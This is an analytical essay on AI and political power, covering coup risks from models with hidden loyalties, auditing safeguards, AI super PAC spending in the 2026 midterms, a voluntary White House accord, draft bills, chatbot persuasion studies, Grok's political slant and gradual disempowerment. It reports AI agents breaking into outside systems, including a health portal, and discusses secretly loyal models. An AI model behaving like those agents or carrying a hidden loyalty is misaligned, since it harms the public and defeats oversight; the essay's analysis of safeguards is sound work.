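The evidence on whether AI is accelerating AI research is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published at the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements may be true, because AI can contribute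 a great deal to each advance while the overall pace stays about the same. Its help might only make up for problems getting harder, for example.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in September, writing that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI (quoted in rahulxyz, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*). rahulxyz thinks people should ignore what the labs say about risk because they have kept releasing stronger models after each warning. That is a fair reason to doubt the labs' intentions, but it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the speed of research, which he is well placed to observe. Cotra's premise is therefore more plausible now than when she wrote in June. But nothing published so far shows research moving several times faster, and a modest speed-up would not turn a lead of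 a few months into domination.

### Force, rivals and detection

Governments can arrest executives, cut off electricity and occupy data centres, and a company can't do anything similar to a government. This is the main reason why nonplus gives company leaders only 8 percent. The counterargument is that force is useful only if the government sees the danger in time and the people or machines carrying out its orders obey. If the army had already installed AI with a hidden loyalty, as in the story about Reeves, the government's own weapons would be part of the threat. But preparing this takes years, during which the company would be as vulnerable as any other business.

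The argument from physical force does not help against a president, because he commands that force. The country is protected because American soldiers would probably refuse to help him seize power. AI has not changed this so far, since the armed forces still consist of people. A president who wanted an army of robots would need Congress to pay for it over several budgets, and opponents could notice the plan in advance. The danger would be greater if the military automated itself for ordinary reasons, such as cost or competition with China, and put off deciding whom the machines should obey.

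Competitors and foreign governments also watch the leading companies closely. A rival firm has a strong incentive to report a competitor that seems to be planning something illegal, and employees can leak information. Davidson and his co-authors answer that a project can replace its employees with AI, and that people with weaker AI may not understand what they see. Their answer is convincing only if the project has a large lead, and no company clearly has one now.

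The people who could stop a power grab might cooperate in it. In Kastner's scenario, the government forces competing AI companies to merge, which removes the chief executive's rivals. The route that nonplus ranks among the two largest, a democratic leader allied with an AI company, works in a similar way. A president and an AI company normally restrain each other, because the company controls the model and the president controls the police and the army. If they act together, both restraints disappear. They would still need to trust each other, and it is not obvious that they could. After the coup, the president could arrest the company's leader, and that leader might have given the AI a hidden loyalty to himself.

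The argument about hidden loyalties is harder to assess. A plotter would have to control precisely what a model does in a rare situation that he couldn't test in public, while keeping its behavior normal the rest of the time. This will be difficult as long as developers can't align models reliably. If they learn how, their knowledge of how a model's goals form should also help inspectors find hidden goals.

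But inspectors can find a hidden loyalty only if they have access to the model. The authors worry most about a project so far ahead that the inspectors' tools no longer work on its models. A chief executive might also control the company's own auditors. The authors' argument about the danger of secret loyalties is therefore strongest when a single project has a big lead and no outside inspection, and fairly weak while several companies are about equally advanced and outsiders can examine their models.

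### Safeguards, and who would hold them

Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, being open about what models can do, monitoring how people inside a company use its AI, and making security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with training. Much of this would also protect against AI that develops bad goals by accident, because auditing for those goals is much like auditing for hidden loyalties. Companies that already do this work to guard against accidents would mainly have to extend it to their own leaders, which is harder for an employee to propose.

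For testing, AI companies use "helpful-only" models, which they train to assist with any request. Anyone planning to seize power would want one, so companies could also create these models only when a test requires one and delete them afterwards.

Cotra favours two legal requirements. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that no one could keep the best AI to themselves. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to prevent the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to check that companies met both requirements.

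A law that forced companies to sell their strongest models would be reckless if those models really are too dangerous to release, as many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believe. The companies could also stop using the models internally, but they would lose a great deal, and a competitor might not do the same. A compromise would be to give access only to a few outsiders, such as government testers and independent auditors. That would not spread the models' benefits very widely, but somebody outside the company would know what the models could do.

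Keeping several companies evenly matched has a similar drawback. Cotra notes that a closer race leaves each less time to work on alignment and control. A single cautious project would have more time, but it would also be more useful for a coup like the one Reeves led.

Enforcing the safeguards also shifts power between the government and AI companies. Davidson and his co-authors suggest that companies enforce their terms of service by technical means, so that a government could not use a model for a coup. Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude were written terms without technical enforcement, and the Pentagon still would not accept them. A limit built into the software would have come much closer to the veto that Pete Hegseth said no supplier would have. It would protect the country from a president who wanted to misuse AI, but it would give the company more power. Government oversight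 of AI companies would make a coup by a company's chief executive less likely, but it would also give the executive branch more influence over the models.

For this reason, neither the president nor the companies should have sole control of the safeguards. Hadshar has suggested ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI, so that a legislature or court would not have much weaker tools than the president. Congress could also fund only military AI that refuses clearly unlawful orders, and buy from several suppliers so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems could not affect the whole force. These steps would be useful even if the risk of a coup were 1 percent, since the same systems could make smaller abuses easier.

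Fear of a coup could also make matters worse. A president who believes that an AI company might seize power has a reason to put his own allies in charge of it, and he could sincerely describe this as a precaution. The company's leaders could say the same if they distrust the president and want to act first.

The authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. They still expect safeguards to help, partly because removing some of them requires more than one person's consent, and partly because many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity appeared. They also argue that even powerful people should support the safeguards now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize control. That argument depends on the uncertainty lasting. A company tied with its rivals has good reason to accept limits on whoever wins, but it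 would have less reason if it learned, perhaps from an unreleased model, that it was about to win.

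## AI companies' influence on laws, elections and public opinion

An AI company can influence the people who write the rules it must follow, even if it could never overpower the state. Banks and oil companies do the same through donations, draft bills and access to presidents. AI companies can also exert influence through their products, which hundreds of millions of people use to ask questions, including some about politics.

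### What the money bought in the midterms

Most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts the 2026 total for AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

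Two networks with different aims supplied most of this money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit in February (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. This condition may limit election spending less than it appears to, since a gift that covers a group's other work can free its allies' money for campaigning.

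They fought hardest over the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. More than a quarter of all the AI money in federal races went into that primary. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Even if Leading the Future's money decided the race, the nomination still went to a critic of the industry.

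The table adds some smaller bets, using amounts from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12, primary | $8.1 million against Bores (D) | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
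| Florida 25 | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1 | $590,000 for Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1 | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in her primary | – | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8 | – | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2 | – | $960,000 for Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | About $270,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

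White's figure for South Carolina is closer to $4.1 million. The Democrat there, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. The Florida race shows that the two networks align poorly with the parties, since the network that favours regulation spent more than three times as much on the Republican as its rival spent on the Democrat.

Both networks had become cautious by the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

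Overall win rates are a poor guide to a super PAC's influence, because it can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. At one point in the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won and only one had lost, but that count doesn't separate safe races from competitive ones. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes that distinction for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as the model for the AI groups. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 of the races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

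The money may still have helped the candidates who lost. Most of those in the table were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere, so they might have lost by more without it. The sums were also tiny for this industry. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and $79 million is less than a hundredth of one percent of that. The networks could spend many times as much in 2028.

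The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that researchers had collected more than 175 of the groups' ads by August and found that most did not discuss AI. A voter who sees an ad about immigration or prices can't easily tell that the sponsor's concern is AI. The newspaper also reports that more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state-level races, where ads get less scrutiny and winning a seat costs less.

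### A promise at the White House

AI companies have had more success with the president than with voters. On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page commitment with Donald Trump. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to prevent unintended intrusions, an outside auditor, and a board committee at each company to review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump, who still opposes federal legislation, called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

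Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, argues that this was regulatory capture, because the companies whose agents had escaped won the right to supervise themselves, with a presidential endorsement, and no public authority will receive the auditors' reports. He also gives a reason to doubt that the companies will volunteer bad news. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

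Not all the signatories saw the deal the same way. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as finished.

In early December the companies agreed to deadlines for safety measures. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each must hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January. These commitments are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Still, publishing the dates makes it easier to criticize a company that misses them.

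The companies made these promises to a White House task force, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side in the dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic, at least, has reason to worry about displeasing this administration. The accord may therefore increase the president's power over the companies as well as their power over him, because each side now depends on the other's goodwill and neither can rely on a statute.

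### Anthropic's draft and three tougher bills

Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

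Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least bothersome audit. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no weight to the department's expertise. The judge would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of releasing the model.

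Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a draft need not include everything a company wants, but complains that Anthropic had revealed how little it would settle for.

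A better defence of the court requirement than Cimino's is that a power to ban models by order would give a president with a grudge an effective way to punish a company. An administration had just tried to punish Anthropic for its contract terms, and judges stopped most of that effort. But this is an argument for prompt review by a judge, which a bill could provide after an emergency halt, and it doesn't justify telling the judge to weigh only one side's losses.

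By December the bills before Congress were much tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and the table lists them alongside Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Ask a federal court | Mostly overridden |
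| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Commerce Department blocks it | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Refuse the approval needed for release | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Department blocks it | Stronger ones survive |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of it would take 18 months to come into force, a long time in this field. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

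None of them is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The president can also veto any bill that Congress passes.

### Capture or lobbying?

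In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as an industry, through its own efforts, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. This standard is demanding because showing that a company lobbied and liked the outcome isn't enough to meet it. The same outcome might have happened without the lobbying.

The legislative record mostly does not show AI companies controlling lawmaking. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted. California then passed SB 53, New York passed the RAISE Act and Illinois passed SB 315. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked AI money in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign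 trail* (2026). In Congress, the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Six months later, none of the three leading federal bills overrides the stronger state laws.

Companies won some of these fights. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after OpenAI, Meta and many investors opposed it, and New York's governor softened the RAISE Act before signing it. This looks like ordinary lobbying, in which an industry gets part of what it wants.

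The companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Public First, the network it backs, spent money against Leading the Future's side in New York and Florida. This helps legislators, who can get a technical answer to one company's objections from its competitor. But it protects the public only where the companies' interests differ. Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, which is also Leading the Future's main goal, so legislators may hear much the same advice from both camps on that question.

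The White House accord comes closer to capture. Officials adopted a policy of self-supervision for the companies soon after serious failures, and the two groups exchange staff (Dean Ball is one example). But there is no proof that the companies' efforts led to the policy. Trump opposed regulation for his own reasons, and a Congress that passed only 49 laws in a year could fail to regulate AI without any lobbying. If the auditors find serious faults in 2027 and the administration does nothing, the charge of capture will be much stronger.

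### How far a chatbot can move a voter

Many voters use chatbots, and in December 2025 two teams published large experiments on how well a chatbot can change a person's political views.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in Science. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then talked for several minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their mind. The researchers covered 707 issues and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation. The conversations shifted opinions considerably more than reading a message written by a model did, and between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

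The study mainly examined what makes a model persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than a point on average. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27 percent. The most useful instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. The version that combined the best methods moved people by about 16 points, and by about 26 if they had disagreed at the start.

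The same methods made the models less accurate. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in that most persuasive version were inaccurate. The falsehoods do not seem to have made it more persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to invent facts was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the errors is that a model instructed to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports experiments in which AI models argued for election candidates. About two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians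 and 2,118 Poles, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The American effects were smaller presumably because Americans had already heard more about Trump. The models relied mostly on evidence and politeness, and one that could not use facts was much less persuasive. In all three countries, the models that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, and they do not depend on the best AI. Hackenburg and his co-authors trained a small open-weight model to persuade about as well as a much larger commercial one. A campaign or a foreign government could do the same without permission from OpenAI or Anthropic.

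### Outside the laboratory

All the participants in these experiments had agreed to be paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. Outside the experiments, voters can end the conversation at any time, and those who would choose to hear a chatbot praise a candidate mostly support that candidate already.

In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson tested how being able to choose what to watch alters the effect of partisan news on television audiences. The news changed participants' views when they had to watch it. When they could switch to entertainment, many did, and the average effect shrank. Political campaigns also struggle to persuade people. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mail and other contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice was zero.

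A rough calculation shows how much a laboratory effect can shrink:

average shift = share of voters reached × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts

Britain's AI Security Institute found that about 13 percent of eligible voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election. If chatbots had shifted all of those voters in the same direction by 3.9 points, the pro-Harris model's effect, and 40 percent of that shift had lasted, the average shift across all eligible voters would have been about 0.2 points (0.13 × 3.9 × 0.4). With the larger effect measured in Canada and Poland, it would have been about 0.5 points. These estimates measure changes in attitude, not votes, and most of those voters were asking for information from models that nobody had told to persuade them. More people use chatbots now, so the 13 percent share has probably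 grown.

The 2026 campaign shows no sign of a large one-sided effect from AI. Frances Lee found that Republican losses in the House were close to what the president's approval rating would predict, so chatbots are unlikely to have moved millions of votes. A shift of half a point would not show up in that comparison, so a small effect is still possible. AI was more visible as a campaign issue than as a means of persuasion. According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, where an industry with great power over opinion would surely have used it.

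### Who sets the slant

The assumption that every conversation pushes people the same way is unrealistic for a political campaign, because a rival campaign will push the other way. It is more realistic for a company that runs a popular chatbot, because people choose to use the chatbot and the company can change all of its answers at once.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has shown how easily an owner can change a chatbot's political answers. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its standing instructions. In July the company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction. Also in July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western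 civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the New York Times asked successive versions of Grok a standard set of political questions and found that the answers to more than half had moved to the right, although some on social issues had moved left.

People noticed these changes because they were crude and because Grok answers in public on X. A subtler slant in private conversations would be much harder to detect, and it could also sway people who do not share it. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Republicans and Democrats make political decisions with help from a chatbot, which for some participants leaned left or right. Participants tended to move towards the chatbot's side whatever their own party, though those who knew more about AI moved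 less.

Governments can also influence the political slant of AI models. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The complaint that models lean left had a real basis. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered political questions, and even Democrats thought that most of the models leaned left on many of the questions.

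The order is also fairly limited. It covers only what the government buys, and a supplier can satisfy much of it by disclosing its instructions and tests. But officials decide what counts as neutral, and the order's own example of bias is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause the president's opponents support. A company that wants federal contracts also has a reason to adjust the model it sells to the public, because maintaining separate versions costs money. A later president could keep the order and use a different example of bias.

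An owner has more direct control over an AI model than a government does, since Musk could change Grok overnight without anyone's agreement. But people can leave Grok for a competitor, while a government that buys from all the large companies can influence all of them together. Disclosure would help in both cases. If companies had to publish their models' standing instructions and let outsiders test each version on the same political questions, people could at least see when a model's slant changed. Disclosure would not reveal everything, because training can also produce a slant that doesn't appear in the instructions.

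### Does AI weaken institutions by design?

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, think AI damages institutions whether or not anyone intends to persuade. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that courts, universities and the press work because people in defined roles build up expertise, argue with one another and answer for their decisions. The design of AI systems, they say, undermines this by making it easy to hand over work that used to teach people something, skip the deliberation that made a decision legitimate, and consult a machine instead of a colleague.

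Some good evidence supports the claim about expertise, though it comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, but a fall of that size after a few months is worrying. A judge who stops drafting opinions, or a reporter who stops reading documents, might lose skill in the same way.

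The best reply is that AI's design makes some uses easy but not inevitable, and much depends on the rules under which institutions adopt it. Conversations with AI can persuade voters, but they can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a model that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. AI can also bring people together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a model to draft statements that groups of British people could agree on after disagreeing about a political question. Participants preferred the model's drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

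Hartzog and Silbey could answer that researchers built those systems for a civic purpose, while most people use commercial products built for convenience. That is fair, and it shifts the dispute from AI's nature to who pays for it and what they ask it to do. It also makes "death sentence" too strong. In 2023, within months of the first chatbots' release, courts began fining lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Lawyers still do it, so fines are only a partial remedy, but a court that checks citations can still enforce its standards and hold someone responsible. Lost expertise is harder to address because nobody files a complaint when a junior lawyer or reporter fails to learn something.

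## Democracy when governments no longer need citizens' work

Some writers expect democracy to weaken even if nobody sets out to weaken it by plotting a coup or slanting a chatbot, because AI would make citizens less useful to the people who govern them. Their argument, which Ball also made in August, starts from citizens' bargaining power. Rulers need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, and people who can withhold these things can demand something in return, such as a vote.

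### Why the rich gave poorer men the vote

In the nineteenth century, small elites in Western Europe gave the vote to people who would predictably use it to tax them. Britain extended the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8 to 19 percent of national product between 1867 and 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites did this mainly because they feared revolution. Handouts would have been cheaper, but the poor could see that they would stop once the danger had passed. The vote was harder to take back, and it let the poor set future taxes.

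Oddly, the theory implies that an elite can avoid sharing power if the poor can threaten revolt all the time. The constant threat forces the elite to keep paying the poor, so they believe its promises. The two economists think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state instead of sharing power.

History gives the theory some support. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But elites' values were also changing, rival factions wanted new supporters, and the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that these factors helped, especially in winning votes for women. They claim only that the threat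 of revolution was the major reason poorer people gained the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Bargaining power therefore explains part of how democracy began, though it may explain less of why it has lasted.

### When a strike costs less

Reduced to its core, the theory holds that rulers concede when

chance of mass refusal × loss if it happens > cost of conceding

Refusal can mean a strike, a tax revolt, a mutiny or a revolution. The numbers in the table are invented and scaled so that the rulers' yearly income is 100.

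| Situation | Chance of refusal | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Cost of conceding | Rulers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 30% | 80 | 24 | 15 | Concede |
| Machines can do half the strikers' work | 30% | 40 | 12 | 15 | Refuse |
| AI also helps police stop protests early | 10% | 40 | 4 | 15 | Refuse |
| AI also makes a decent income for everyone cheap | 10% | 40 | 4 | 3 | Concede |

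Rulers can also pay for repression. In a companion paper, Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), the elite hires an army if the army costs less than the elite would lose to taxes under democracy. Suppose an army strong enough to prevent any unrest costs 20. In the first situation, conceding is cheaper, but if automation cuts the army's cost to 5, the rulers will choose repression even though a strike could still cost them 80.

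The last row is the hopeful case. A very productive economy might let rulers keep everyone comfortable at little cost, so even a weak threat would be enough to make them do it. But they would be conceding money, which they could stop paying if the threat weakened further. Nineteenth-century workers had good reason to want votes rather than money. By the same logic, people who expect to lose bargaining power should ask, while they still have it, for commitments that are hard to reverse.

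### A state that slowly stops needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to the economy and culture as well as the state. It argues that these systems stay roughly in line with human interests partly because people deliberately steer them through votes and purchases, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought to run. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. As AI takes over that labour, people could gradually lose their influence without any sudden seizure of power.

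A state that taxes wages has a reason to want productive, educated workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law. If AI systems produced most of a country's income, the government could raise its revenue from them and would have less reason to invest in people.

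Governments also depend on people for security. A government can't abuse its population too badly when its soldiers and police come from that population and some of them will refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits. AI could also draft, interpret and apply statutes, until citizens needed their own AI to understand what the law required of them.

No official has to want this outcome. Governments would adopt AI to keep up with foreign rivals, save money, and avoid relying on officials who might take bribes or build their own power bases. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI what to propose, how to write it and what the existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". In their worse case, "absolute disempowerment", people would struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

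The paper's most important claim is that these changes reinforce one another. A government funded by AI profits might spend less on schools. Less educated workers are easier to replace, so a larger share of the government's revenue comes from AI. People who lost their jobs can protest, but automated police make protest less effective, and the companies that gained from replacing workers have more money for lobbying. Remedies can also backfire. A state income for everyone would protect people from poverty but leave them dependent on the state when it needed them least.

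*Gradual Disempowerment* offers mechanisms and historical parallels but no measurements, and it doesn't show that AI has already made any government less responsive. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a weakness because people who are losing out tend to object while they still can, as this November's local votes against AI data centres showed. The feedback Kulveit and his co-authors describe could still happen, but it would have to move faster than that kind of resistance.

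### AI money and oil money

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the supposed tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse governments. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* describes how oil could have this effect. A ruler hires foreign contractors to extract the oil, sells it, and spends the money on security forces, all without needing most of the population.

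Drago and Laine think AI resembles oil more than the steam engine. It takes immense capital, a few companies and states will probably control it, and its owners can earn money from it without employing many people. They expect AI's effects to be worse than oil's, since an oil state still needs people to run its army and its offices, and its oil will run out. In *The Intelligence Curse*, an early version of the argument, Drago expected the result to become permanent within one to five years after AI that is better than people at most economic work becomes widely available.

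A reader of the later essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, called its scenario implausible. The reply was that the series describes a class of concerns that would matter in many scenarios, rather than one scenario. This makes the argument hard to refute as a whole, but Drago and Laine also give a test anyone can apply. They say the curse is taking hold when a government's revenue starts to look like that of Norway, which gets about 30 percent from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 percent.

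The US government is a long way from being able to do without its citizens' work. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on work, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*. Individual income taxes bring in about 49 percent and payroll taxes about 36 percent, according to Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank*. The share from work is less than the combined 85 percent because people also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains.

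The *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) from CBO, Congress's budget office, has newer figures. The government took in about $3.66 trillion from October 2025 to May 2026, and income and payroll taxes made up 86 percent of it. Withheld taxes, most of which employers deduct from pay, made up 69 percent of the total, so three quarters is still a reasonable estimate. Everything else, including corporate taxes and tariffs, came to about 14 percent. Corporate tax receipts fell during those months, even with an AI boom underway, probably in part because a 2025 law lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment at once.

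If AI did replace many workers, the government would first run short of money. Brookings warns that revenue could fall just as more people needed help. For some years, then, officials would have a strong interest in keeping people employed, which is the opposite of the curse. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest that governments could rely on taxing consumption once wages shrink, until AI erodes that base too. A consumption tax would give the state a reason to care how much people can spend. But if people's spending money came mainly from the government, the tax would only return some of the government's own payments.

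Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, calls the concern about the tax base "likely overstated" and advises against redesigning taxes on the assumption that labour income will fall.

### Does oil really harm democracy?

The comparison is only useful if oil has the effect that Drago and Laine suppose. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money pays for repression and lets governments keep taxes low and spending high, which weakens citizens' demands for a say in government.

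Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons may make older differences look like effects of oil. Several Gulf monarchies were monarchies before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. They found that growing dependence on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

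Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that oil began to harm democracy around 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalized the industry, and the money went directly to rulers. If this explanation is right, it matters greatly who receives the income from AI. A president can't spend the profits of OpenAI or Google unless Congress taxes them and approves the spending. Nationalizing the companies, which some people propose as the democratic option, would bring the United States closer to the conditions in which oil harmed democracy.

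There is also better evidence that oil helps dictators survive than that it destroys established democracies. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, the usual example, already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and an attentive press when it found oil in 1969. But established democracies are not always safe, since Venezuela's long-standing democracy did not survive an oil-funded government.

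Norway is also a weaker test than it seems, because the state never stopped needing taxpayers. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages, and the government saves much of the oil money in a fund. No democracy has yet experienced the situation Drago and Laine describe, in which most people's work has no value to the state.

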